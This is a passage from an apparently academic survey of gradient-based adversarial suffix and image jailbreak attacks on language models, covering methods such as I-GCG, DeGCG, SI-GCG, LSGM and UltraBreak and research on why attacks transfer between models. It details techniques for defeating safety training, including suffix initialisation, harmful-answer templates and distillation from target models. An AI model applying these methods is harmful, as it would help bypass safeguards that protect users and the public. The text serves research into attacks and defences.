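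The table shows the effect of each change on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 50 requests.

| Method | ASR | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54% | 510 |
| With harmful guidance | 82% | 955 |
| With the multi-token update | 72% | 418 |
| With easy-to-hard initialisation | 68% | 64 |
| With all three | 100% | 55 |

The new start added seven successes and cut the average number of steps by a factor of eight, a far larger reduction than momentum produced in Zhang and Wei's experiments. The attacker also has to find the first suffix, but if that took 400 steps, it would add about eight steps per request when averaged over the other 49, so most of the reduction would remain. However, Jia and colleagues used I-GCG to solve the first request, so some of the improvement may be due to the other two changes.

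They also tested transfer from Vicuna-7B, and included MAC in the comparison. The first column gives the success rate on the source model.

| Method | Vicuna-7B (source) | Mistral-7B | Starling-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 16% | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| MAC | 100% | 22% | 16% | 14% | 2% |
| I-GCG | 100% | 26% | 20% | 22% | 4% |

All three attacks succeeded on nearly every request to the source model, so a higher source success rate can explain little of the difference in transfer. Zhang and Wei's transfer test lacked this advantage. But the differences in transfer between the three attacks are small. If these tests used the same 50 requests, MAC succeeded on three more requests than GCG on Mistral, two more on GPT-3.5, one more on GPT-4 and the same number on Starling. I-GCG's largest gain over GCG was six requests, on GPT-3.5. By Fisher's exact test, chance would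 produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time.

I-GCG's gains could also come from harmful guidance, which changes the kind of reply the attack optimises for. Jia and colleagues measured the separate effects of I-GCG's three changes only on Llama-2, so their results don't show whether the starting point improved transfer.

### DeGCG: solving the first token first

Besides reusing a solved suffix, an attack can get an informed start by first solving an easier problem, as Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) do in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*. They found that the first token of the target string was much harder to force than later ones, and argued that the full token-forcing loss diverts the search from that token by weighting all tokens equally.

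DeGCG splits the search into two stages. The first minimises only the loss on the first target token, such as "Sure", across many requests. The second starts from the resulting suffix and uses the full target string. In a comparison on Llama-2, the first-token loss fell almost to zero within 100 steps with DeGCG but was still above 10 with ordinary GCG.

Producing "Sure" was not enough, as Zou and colleagues had argued, and success rates stayed low during the first stage. They reached their highest level within about 100 steps of the switch to the full target string.

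Liu and colleagues also ran the two stages on different models. They optimised on 41 requests and tested on 159 others, with a trained classifier as the judge. Each search had 500 steps in total. The table's columns show the model used in both the second stage and the test, and the figures are success rates in per cent.

| First stage | Starling | Llama-2 | Mistral | OpenChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
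| None (ordinary GCG) | 81.2 | 19.5 | 84.4 | 69.4 |
| On Starling | 86.2 | 29.6 | 81.8 | 79.2 |
| On Llama-2 | 82.4 | 39.0 | 86.8 | 78.6 |
| On Mistral | 85.5 | 28.9 | 84.3 | 71.7 |
| On OpenChat | 85.5 | 25.2 | 78.6 | 81.1 |

Liu and colleagues call their two-model method "cross-model transfer", but its second stage uses gradients from the model under attack, which an attacker could not get from a closed model. The results show that starting from a suffix found on one model can help a white-box search on another, but not that the suffix would succeed there unchanged.

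The benefit was largest on Llama-2, the hardest model to attack. On Mistral, three of the four starts did slightly worse than ordinary GCG. A poor start can also lower the success rate. When Liu and colleagues ran ordinary GCG on Starling and continued the search on Llama-2, the rate was 12.6%, compared with 19.5% when they started afresh. A first-token start from Starling gave 29.6%. With starts from OpenChat, the advantage of the first-token search was only 1.9 percentage points, or three requests.

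The published rates don't show how much results vary between runs, which matters because each search produces one suffix for all the requests. In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran GCG ten times against Llama-2-7B-Chat with requests from the same collection, HarmBench, and the success rate ranged from 33.0% to 66.5%. Their search settings were different, but variation this large could explain much of DeGCG's advantage.

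An interleaved version, i-DeGCG, alternates between up to 20 steps on the first token and up to 30 on the full target string. On Llama-2 it beat GCG at all five suffix lengths tested, from 20 to 100 tokens, but its gain on the test requests varied from 1.8 to 29.5 points.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues repeated a finished 20-token suffix four times and used the resulting 80-token suffix as a starting point. After 500 more steps, the success rate on test requests was 54.7%, compared with 34.6% for GCG started from scratch at the same length. However, the repeated suffix had received 1,000 steps in total, compared with 500 for the suffix started from scratch.

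### SI-GCG: restarting with a new target

*Boosting Jailbreak Transferability for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Yan, 2024) introduces SI-GCG. Once the method finds a successful suffix, it restarts from that suffix and uses the model's harmful reply as the new target string. The model can already produce this reply, whereas a fixed target string may have wording that the model would never produce.

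To select each new suffix, SI-GCG also generates replies for the five candidate suffixes with the lowest loss and checks whether the replies are harmful. It keeps the lowest-loss candidate that produced a harmful reply. If none did, it keeps the one with the lowest loss, as GCG does. A third change places the request inside a fixed, readable template that encourages a harmful answer.

The table gives results for 50 requests from a 2024 competition.

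| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 46% | 24% | 540 |
| With the template | 80% | 86% | 280 |
| With the new selection rule | 48% | 28% | 160 |
| With the restart | 56% | 30% | 780 |
| With all three | 96% | 98% | 30 |

The restart added five successes on Llama-2 and three on Vicuna, and used more steps than GCG. The template had a much larger effect. Because the template is ordinary text, it might work without an optimised suffix, but the comparison does not include that test.

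The search probably used only Llama-2, because the paper describes the suffixes as tailored to that model and treats the Vicuna results as evidence of transfer, although it calls both models victims. If so, the restart raised transfer to Vicuna from 24% to 30%, which is weak support for the paper's title. Such rates can change easily, as another of the paper's experiments shows. Adding meaningless punctuation to finished suffixes changed the success rate on Vicuna from 62% to between 18% and 88%, depending on the amount added.

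A later round of the competition allowed only 100 steps and 32 copies per step. The researchers started from suffixes they had already found, and the success rate on Llama-2 rose from 65.7% to 91.4%. A good start should matter more when the search has few steps to recover from a bad one. The paper cites this result as evidence of transfer, although the test was again on Llama-2.

### Compliance-refusal initialisation

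In *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) choose a starting point for each request, rather than using the same one for every request as easy-to-hard initialisation does. They trace the reuse of successful suffixes to a 2024 attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which swaps tokens at random instead of using gradients.

Compliance-refusal initialisation (CRI) groups training requests with similar meanings and optimises one suffix for each group. For each new request, it measures the token-forcing loss with every suffix and starts from the one with the lowest loss. Choosing among 25 suffixes takes 25 loss measurements, while a single standard GCG step takes 512.

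The choice of K, the number of groups, is a compromise. One suffix optimised on all the training requests should work on many new ones, but can't suit them all. Optimising a separate suffix for each training request gives more variety, but each suffix may depend on the wording of its own request. Intermediate values of K are meant to combine these advantages.

LeVi and colleagues justify the selection rule by comparing the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, with and without an attack. During GCG runs against Llama-2, the changes in activation for different requests came to point in similar directions and moved away from the pattern associated with refusal. A starting point that has already moved the activations in this shared direction should need fewer steps, and LeVi and colleagues use its loss as a sign of how far it has moved them.

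They report higher success rates and less computation than with standard starts, across several attacks, models and sets of requests. The starting loss only indirectly indicates how the search will end, as the "fern moss" example shows. CRI also measures this loss on the source model, so its selection rule gives no direct reason to expect better transfer.

### Why a BETAK-style start is difficult for text

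BETAK improves its start by following the hyper-gradient, the response of the pseudo-victims' loss to a change in the starting point. This works because each inner step is a smooth update, so a small change at the start produces a small change at the end. GCG instead chooses one suffix from a set of candidates C:

$$s_{t+1} = \underset{c \in C(s_t)}{\arg\min}\; L(c)$$

If an attacker slightly changed the embedding of one starting token, the candidates' losses would shift a little, but GCG would usually choose the same candidate and produce the same finished suffix. The suffix changes only in jumps, when GCG chooses a different candidate, so its derivative with respect to the start is zero almost everywhere. The hyper-gradient formula multiplies this derivative by the gradient from the pseudo-victim, so the product is also zero almost everywhere. BETAK avoided a similar problem by leaving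 out the sign function, but GCG can't leave out the choice of token.

Trying every nearby starting point would take far too long. Roughly 640,000 suffixes differ from a given suffix by one token, and running a standard 500-step search from each would take about 164 billion loss measurements in total.

The four starting methods above all avoid the hyper-gradient. I-GCG and SI-GCG reuse solved suffixes, DeGCG solves an easier problem first, and CRI selects from a library. CRI comes closest to a bilevel formulation. For N training requests with losses L_i, it looks for a library S of K starts that minimises

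$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{s \in S} L_i(s)$$

This nests one minimisation inside another, but the inner one only picks a start from the library. A BETAK-style objective would instead measure the loss on a different model after a full search from that start.

Continuous relaxation offers a more direct way to learn a starting point. With token mixtures, as in ADC and EGD, the inner steps can be smooth, so an attacker could in principle compute how the final mixture depends on the initial one. But ADC and EGD use these steps to find the suffix itself. Using them to learn a starting point would require backpropagating through many suffix updates, each computed with a model that has billions of parameters, and this already takes a lot of memory with image classifiers. The pseudo-victim would also have to share the source model's vocabulary to receive the same mixtures. Even then, a starting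 point that led to a good final mixture might not lead to a good suffix of real tokens.

### LSGM: reducing the gradient from residual modules

Li, Guo and colleagues changed the gradient but not the starting point. Transfer attacks on images use the source model's gradient, which only imperfectly predicts what will fool the target model. GCG has a similar problem even on the source model, because the gradient only imperfectly predicts the effect of swapping a token. Li and colleagues reasoned that methods which help with the first problem might help with the second.

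One such method is the skip gradient method (SGM). In the BETAK paper's image tests, with ResNet-50 as the source, it raised PGD's untargeted success rate on DenseNet from 36.86% to 51.66%. SGM relies on the structure of residual networks, which include most modern language models. Each block of such a network takes an internal state z, computes an adjustment R(z) and adds it to z:

$$z_{m+1} = z_m + R_m(z_m)$$

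The unchanged copy of z passes through the skip connection, and R is the residual module. In a language model, R is either an attention module, which combines information from different tokens, or a small network that processes each token separately. When computing the gradient, SGM multiplies the module's contribution by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{\partial z_{m+1}}{\partial z_m} = 1 + \gamma\, \frac{\partial R_m(z_m)}{\partial z_m}$$

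Li and colleagues call the version for language models LSGM and set γ to 0.5. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary gradient. As an example with single numbers, suppose the gradient arriving from the next block is −4 and the module's derivative is −0.75. The ordinary result is −4 × (1 − 0.75) = −1, because the module cancels most of the signal from the skip connection. With γ = 0.5, the module's derivative is halved and the result is −4 × (1 − 0.375) = −2.5. This halving applies at every block, so a route through ten modules keeps only about a thousandth of its usual weight.

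Like momentum, LSGM affects only GCG's shortlists.

In GCG runs against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from the two branches pointed in conflicting directions in most blocks, which fits the example. Li and colleagues also replaced the state in one branch with the state from a slightly altered prompt, and found that replacing the skip connection's state changed the loss much more than replacing the module's. This is partly expected, since the skip connection carries everything computed in earlier blocks while each module adds a single adjustment. The attack results are stronger evidence. LSGM raised the share of exact target strings from 54% to 72%, whereas reducing the gradient from the skip connection instead lowered it to zero.

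### LILA: steering one activation

The second method, the intermediate level attack (ILA), first runs an ordinary image attack and records how it changes the activations at one layer. A second attack then pushes the activations further in that direction. When Li and colleagues applied ILA directly to GCG, the share of outputs that exactly matched the target string fell from 54% to 44%.

They traced the failure to using a whole layer. For each layer of Llama-2, they randomly altered suffix tokens and measured how well movement in the recorded direction correlated with the loss. The correlation was never above 0.5, while the ordinary gradient gave correlations above 0.8 after the 14th layer. For some individual token positions, however, the recorded direction tracked the loss better than the gradient did.

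Their version, LILA, therefore changes the gradient at only one position, that of the first target token, halfway through the model. If h⁰ is the activation there with the starting suffix and hᵗ the activation with the current one, LILA makes the replacement

$$\nabla_h L \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\lVert \nabla_h L \rVert_2}{\lVert v \rVert_2}\, v, \qquad v = h^0 - h^t$$

The fraction scales v to the length of the gradient it replaces. Because the search moves against the gradient, it favours tokens that push the activation further in the direction it has moved since the start. LILA thus resembles momentum, but it accumulates actual changes in one activation instead of past gradients. It needs no preliminary attack because it gets the direction from the current suffix.

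### White-box gains and transfer

Li and colleagues tested both changes on 100 requests, with a new 20-token suffix for each. To save time, they measured only 20 copies per step, or 160 on Phi-3. The first row of the table gives the results of GCG with its usual 512 copies.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 512 copies | 44% | 40% | 92% | 61% |
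| GCG, fewer copies | 38% | 33% | 74% | 59% |
| With LSGM | 62% | 43% | 88% | 64% |
| With LILA | 59% | 48% | 80% | 61% |
| With both | 68% | 52% | 93% | 68% |

On Llama-2-7B, the combination's success rate was 24 percentage points higher than standard GCG's, and it took three minutes per suffix instead of 85. Better shortlists can therefore make up for measuring far fewer candidates. On Mistral, the two success rates were almost the same, so the benefit was speed.

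The researchers then optimised single suffixes on ten requests and tested them on 510 others, repeating each search ten times. On Llama-2-7B, GCG averaged 26.7%, ranging from 0.4% to 55.8%. The combination averaged 60.3%, and its worst run scored 35.2%, above GCG's average. The repeated runs make this evidence more reliable than the single-run results for DeGCG.

"I-GCG" usually means Jia and colleagues' method, but the later paper *Claudini* uses the name for Li and colleagues' method and lists Jia and colleagues' multi-token update as "MC-GCG". *Claudini*'s "I-GCG+LSGM", the strongest published method that the study gave its AI agents, therefore doesn't include easy-to-hard initialisation.

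*Claudini* also tested attacks on a newer open model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The method it calls I-GCG succeeded on 19 of 40 requests (47.5%) and MAC on 16 (40%). One agent reached 80% by combining MC-GCG with iterated local search, a general technique that alters a stuck solution and searches again from there. Changing the starting point during a search may therefore also help, though this test was white-box too.

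To test transfer, Li and colleagues took the ten suffixes that each method had produced on Llama-2-7B and sent them unchanged to GPT-3.5-Turbo with 100 new requests. The average success rate was 38.3% for GCG's suffixes (range 24% to 48%) and 45.2% for the combination's (35% to 81%). Much of the difference comes from the suffix that reached 81%. Without the best suffix from each group, the averages are 37.2% and 41.2%. The combination's worst suffix also did better than GCG's worst, so the gain may be real, but it is only 7 points, compared with 34 on Llama-2-7B.

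## Why some attacks carry over to other models and others do not, 2024–2026

Gains on the source model often shrink on other models. To find out why, some groups have measured what a successful suffix does to a model's internal state, and others have compared the source and target models directly. Many of the experiments tested suffixes on new requests to a single model, so they explain universality better than transfer.

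### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\mathrm{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\mathrm{harmless}}$$

Each a is the list of activation values at a chosen layer for the last token of one request. The refusal direction, v, is the difference between the two averages. Subtracting v from a model's activations makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

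Ball and colleagues used this direction to study why some suffixes work on requests other than the one they were optimised for. On each of four open models, they ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 requests, then tried each of the 10,000 resulting suffixes on the other 99 requests.

They measured three quantities. Refusal connectivity is the dot product of the refusal direction v and the plain request's activation, so it is high when the request alone strongly activates that direction. Suffix push is how much the suffix reduces this product. Orthogonal shift is the size of the change the suffix causes perpendicular to v. For example, if v is (1, 0) and the suffix changes the activation from (4, 1) to (1, 3), the connectivity is 4, the push is 4 − 1 = 3 and the orthogonal shift is 3 − 1 = 2.

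The table shows how strongly each quantity predicted success in a regression that included all three. A coefficient of β means that an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^β. In the last column, Llama 3.2 is the source model and Qwen the target.

| | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama 3.2 to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 | −1.26 |
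| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Suffix push was the strongest predictor of success on three of the four models. Increasing it by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by about 37 on Llama 2. Orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, which was positive on some models and negative on others. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation on any model.

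The push may be partly a sign of success rather than its cause. Ball and colleagues measured activations at the end of the user's input, just before the reply begins. By then the model may already have done much of the computation that determines whether it refuses. If so, a suffix that is about to succeed would show a large push regardless of why it works.

Only the last column concerns transfer between models, from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, and it uses 9,900 pairs of suffixes and requests, compared with 990,000 for each of the other columns. In the opposite direction, too few attacks succeeded for the regression to find any significant effect. Ball and colleagues compare the last column with Qwen's own results, which suggests that they measured the push inside Qwen. An attacker with only black-box access to the target could not measure this, and could use the push on the source model to predict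 transfer only if a large push there went with a large push on the target.

They also ran two kinds of intervention. In one, they rephrased requests and found that wordings that activated the refusal direction more strongly were harder to attack, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2).

In the other, they changed GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 to reward suffix push. They built 2,000 suffixes for 20 requests and tried each suffix on all 20. At the best of six settings, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 (1.4% to 2.1%), but the two strongest settings did worse than ordinary GCG. Rewarding orthogonal shift raised successes from 29 to 53 out of 2,000 at its best setting. These totals include each suffix's own request, so some of the extra successes don't involve a new request. The results are therefore modest evidence that push helps a suffix generalise across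 requests. They are not direct evidence about transfer, because the experiment didn't test the suffixes on a second model.

In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2025), Huang, Shah and colleagues also proposed using refusal in the search. Angell, Brinkmann and He later adapted this approach in an experiment that did test transfer.

### Attention hijacking

Suffix push describes the state of the model after it has read the suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied how the suffix produces that state. In a language model, information passes from one token to later tokens only through attention. Chat software inserts fixed marker tokens between the user's message and the reply. The activation at the last of these markers determines the first token of the reply.

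Blocking attention from the suffix to these markers made almost all of 1,000 previously successful attacks on Gemma2-2B fail. Most still failed when the reply was forced to begin with agreement. In the reverse test, copying the attention outputs at the markers from successful attacks into failed attacks on the same requests made most of the failed attacks succeed.

To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, they split the attention output Y at the last marker into one piece for each group of earlier tokens. For a group T that contributes Y_T, the dominance score is

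$$D_T = \frac{Y_T \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

The groups' scores add up to 1. If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0), so the suffix scores 12/16 = 0.75 and the request scores 0.25. Ben-Tov and colleagues call it hijacking when one group scores much higher than the rest. GCG suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as other added text, including handwritten instructions to comply, while the request's own contribution almost disappeared.

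This may be an earlier stage of the process that Ball and colleagues measured. If little information about the harmful request reaches the last marker, the activation there should point less strongly along the refusal direction.

Among 350 suffixes for Gemma2, those with higher dominance scores tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation peaked at 0.55 at layer 20, and a test on separate requests gave similar values. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest correlation was 0.62. The pattern also held among attacks that ended in refusal, which weakens the explanation that hijacking is only a by-product of success.

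They then added a reward for attention from the suffix to the markers and optimised each suffix on a single request. The table gives the average share of test requests on which a suffix succeeded.

| Model | GCG | GCG with attention reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2 ± 2.1% | 20.9 ± 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1 ± 0.5% | 9.5 ± 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1 ± 3.1% | 38.6 ± 2.8% |

The gains on Gemma and Llama are large relative to the reported uncertainty, but the gain on Qwen is not. Starting the search from a handwritten instruction to comply gave mostly similar gains without changing the loss, and produced strong hijacking from the outset. This could explain part of the benefit other researchers found when they reused successful suffixes as starting points.

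Weakening hijacking made the attacks less effective. When the researchers reduced the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's message to a tenth of their size, the success rate on a chosen set of attacks fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by no more than 2.2 points.

This is stronger causal evidence than Ball and colleagues offer, but it again concerns one model at a time. A suffix that dominates attention in Gemma might not do so in Llama, which has different attention weights. To connect hijacking with transfer, researchers would need to measure each suffix's dominance on both the source and target models and compare both measurements with its success on the target.

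### Similarity between models

If suffixes exploit how a model represents its input, they should transfer best between models with similar representations. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this prediction in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

Activations from two models are hard to compare directly because they may have different lengths and arrange the same information differently. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts each model places close together. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model, took the activation at the last token about 80% of the way through the layers, and linked each prompt to its 100 nearest neighbours. If G and G′ are the sets of links for two models, their similarity is

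$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

Suppose the nearest neighbours of a prompt about bread are prompts about cake and pizza in one model, and prompts about cake and ovens in the other. The models share one of the three distinct neighbours, the cake prompt, so their similarity for the bread prompt is 1/3.

Angell and colleagues used a fixed set of 10,329 attack prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. They sampled ten replies to each prompt from each model. A prompt's strength on a model is the judge's average score for the ten replies, and its success depends on the highest score. For each pair of models, they calculated how well strength on one model separated the prompts that succeeded on the other from those that failed.

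Attack strength predicted transfer well for every pair of highly similar models. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so strong transfer does not require similarity as measured here. The relationship was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The transfer measure shows whether the same prompts tend to work on both models, not how often they work, and the researchers chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best. The most similar models may also share training data or safety methods, which could explain the pattern without any direct effect of similarity.

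To test for a causal effect, Angell and colleagues made source models more like their targets by fine-tuning them on the targets' replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, a process called distillation. They also included each source model's own refusals so that it would keep its safety training. They did this for three pairs of models. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when they trained Qwen-2.5-14B on Gemma-2-27B's replies, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

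They ran GCG on each student before and after distillation. Following Huang and colleagues, they replaced the usual agreeable opening in the target string with a harmful reply, recorded from the distilled student after they removed its refusal direction. The resulting suffixes transferred better after distillation in all three pairs, at every level of source strength tested, and so did prompts from the fixed set.

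This supports Zou and colleagues' suspicion that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT replies made GPT-3.5 easier to attack. It also means an attacker could improve transfer by collecting harmless replies from a closed model. But besides changing the similarity score, distillation teaches the student the target's wording and style, which could make an optimised suffix more effective. Transfer also did not rise in step with similarity during training, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. Distilling the student from an unrelated model and testing it on the same target would help to separate these possibilities.

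Low strength might explain why attacks sometimes fail to transfer even between models in the same family, as happened with the two Llama-2 chat models that Meade and colleagues tested.

### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

Gupta and colleagues argue that attacks on the input can transfer because they alter something every model can receive, such as text. An attack on a representation directly alters one model's internal numbers, and they argue that it usually cannot transfer unless the other model arranges its representations in a similar way.

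Their proof uses two models that always give the same output for the same input. The first calculates w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and w is a list of weights. The second transforms the representation with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts its weights to compensate:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{\top} w$$

Changing x affects both outputs equally. If the attacker instead adds δ to each model's representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. Suppose the second model swaps the two coordinates, and w is (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) then raises the first model's output by 1 and leaves the second model's output unchanged, because the second output depends only on the other coordinate.

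If Q is a random rotation and δ is the strongest attack on the first model, the effect on the second model is as likely to hinder the attacker as to help. Its typical size is about √(2/(πH)) times the effect on the first model, where H is the number of values in the representation. For H = 4,096, that is about 1.2%.

The proof explains why representation attacks often fail to transfer, but not why input attacks succeed, because it assumes that both models compute the same function. Under that assumption, any input attack must transfer. Real models compute different functions, and the failures of GCG suffixes show that these differences can prevent transfer.

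To test the argument on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same design but different random seeds. Perturbations of the input image worked almost as well on the other classifiers as on the one they were made for, but perturbations of internal layers mostly failed to transfer.

A soft prompt is a sequence of embedding vectors that need not match real tokens. Soft prompts optimised on one language model rarely worked on an independently developed model, even when their vectors had the right length. They often worked on fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model, where matching activations had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

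Gupta and colleagues also optimised GCG suffixes on pairs of vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and tested the suffixes without images on 14 other such models. A single suffix could succeed on anywhere from none to all of the test requests, depending on the target. Models built on the same language model as the source tended to be more vulnerable. Using text therefore makes transfer possible, but whether it happens still seems to depend partly on how similar the models are.

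### Image jailbreaks as a test case

An image jailbreak is an image optimised to make a vision-language model comply with a harmful text request. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 models and found almost no transfer between them, even when they optimised an image on eight models at once. Transfer might have been expected, because perturbations transfer between image classifiers.

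Gupta and colleagues attribute this to how these models process images. A vision encoder converts the image into features, and a projector turns those features into vectors that the language model can use. Developers often train the projector separately for each model. Gupta and colleagues compared the projectors' outputs for the same images and found no two models closely aligned. An image perturbation may behave like an attack on an internal representation, because each projector turns it into something different. When the researchers instead optimised the projector's output directly against the language model, the attacks transferred.

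This stretches the original distinction, because an image is an input and every vision-language model can receive the same pixels. If images can count as representation attacks, transfer depends on how similarly two models process the attacker's change, wherever the attacker makes it. That is close to the argument by Angell and colleagues.

It also leaves open whether a different search could find images that many projectors process similarly. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that it can. Its method, UltraBreak, optimises one image on a single source model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and changes the usual search in two ways.

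One change limits the kinds of image that the search can find by randomly moving, rotating and resizing the image at each step before showing it to the model, and by penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. An image that depends on exact pixel values will do badly under these conditions. The finished images contained shapes that resembled writing. Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes transfer because many vision-language models learn to read text in images.

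The other change replaces the token-forcing loss. For each position t in the reply, the method averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, to obtain an expected embedding μ_t. It compares this with e_t, a weighted average of the embeddings of the current and later target tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - \cos(\mu_t, e_t)\right)$$

The new loss can fall when the model favours a word whose embedding is similar to the target word's, whereas the token-forcing loss falls only when the exact target becomes more likely. The new loss also varied more smoothly in plots around partly optimised images.

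UltraBreak also adds a text instruction to each request on how to begin the reply, so the image is only part of the attack. The table gives percentage success rates on AdvBench with parts of the method removed.

| Input | Qwen2-VL (source) | Qwen-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | GLM-4.1V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 2.1 |
| Text instruction, no optimised image | 10.2 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 91.2 | 2.1 |
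| Image without the constraints | 63.3 | 27.7 | 2.3 | 80.0 | 9.4 |
| Image with token-forcing loss | 57.7 | 51.5 | 2.9 | 88.9 | 17.3 |
| Full method | 72.7 | 71.9 | 35.8 | 92.9 | 30.0 |

On LLaVA, the text instruction explains nearly all of the result. On the other three target models, the optimised image raised the success rate by 28 to 62 points over the instruction alone, which is good evidence that the image itself transferred. Constraints improved transfer even with the ordinary loss, but on Qwen2.5-VL the attack needed changes to both the constraints and the loss to succeed more than a few times.

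Transfer to commercial models was weaker. On a milder set of requests, the success rate rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. The rates suggest about 50 requests per model, so each gain would be five to seven requests. Cui and colleagues also tested an earlier image attack, VAJM. On the open target models, its average success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for plain requests on two benchmarks and seven points lower on the third. This is consistent with the earlier failures and suggests that the new search, rather than easier target models, produced most of the improvement.

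*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts with two successful images and searches for a curved path of images between them. On Qwen3-VL-8B, all 21 images sampled from the path succeeded, compared with 12 of 21 on a straight line between the same two images. The paper's reported gains include success rates 25 percentage points higher than FigStep's on GPT-5.6 and 27 points higher on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FigStep is an attack that writes instructions into an image.

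To make images transfer, Zhang and colleagues train two small classifiers on the target models' observed behaviour. One predicts whether a target will answer, the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful, and the search uses both. The attacker must therefore query the targets before building the image, which requires more access than a usual transfer attack. Zhang and colleagues also note that some successful images on a path do not transfer, so finding a broad region of low loss on the source model does not guarantee transfer.

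### What these explanations imply for momentum

Explanations based on a model's internal state give momentum no direct role, because the token-forcing loss does not reward suffix push or attention dominance. Momentum could still increase either one when the search covers many requests, because a token that weakens the refusal direction for every request should keep a good average score, unlike one that depends on a single request's wording. This would mainly improve universality, which fits MAC's larger gains in the many-request attack on Vicuna.

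The starting text can affect the model's internal state more directly. Ben-Tov and colleagues began with text that already dominated the model's attention, and the search kept some of that advantage. MAC starts from an ordinary suffix, which provides no comparable information.

If transfer depends on similarity between models, momentum could help only by making attacks stronger on the source model, because changing the search does not make the source and target more alike. Success rates can hide differences in strength, since a suffix that works in six of ten replies and one that works in all ten may both count as successes. This could have happened in the test by Jia and colleagues, where both MAC and GCG succeeded on almost every source request and MAC transferred slightly better. A fair comparison would need suffixes of equal strength on the source model, as well as equal success rates.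 If transfer depends instead on whether an attack changes inputs or representations, MAC and GCG should transfer equally well, since both produce ordinary text.

The best argument for momentum is still the one Dong and colleagues made for image classifiers in 2017, that a steadier search avoids solutions that work on only one model. UltraBreak supports the broader idea that reducing overfitting improves transfer, but it reduces overfitting by changing the inputs and the loss. Its optimiser, Adam, already includes momentum, and the search still overfitted badly when unconstrained, so momentum alone was not enough there. UltraBreak's random changes to the image are closer to SM-GCG's spatial momentum, which averages gradients over altered versions of a prompt, than to MAC's momentum, which averages them over past steps.

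## Attacks designed for transfer, 2025–2026

UltraBreak improved the transfer of image jailbreaks partly by no longer requiring one exact target string. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already made a similar change to text attacks in *Guiding not Forcing*. Later papers call this text method TransferAttack or GJO (guided jailbreaking optimisation).

### TransferAttack: relaxing the target string

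Yang and colleagues argue that the token-forcing loss penalises adversarial strings that already jailbreak the model. A harmful reply often opens with different words from the target, so the string that produced it still has a high loss. The search then continues until it finds a string that forces the exact wording, and such a string is more likely to depend on quirks of the source model.

They divide the loss into three parts. Below, a is the target string of k tokens, aᵗ is the opening of the harmful reply that the model actually gives, and s is the number of tokens that must be right for the attack to work. The subscripts show which tokens count towards the loss.

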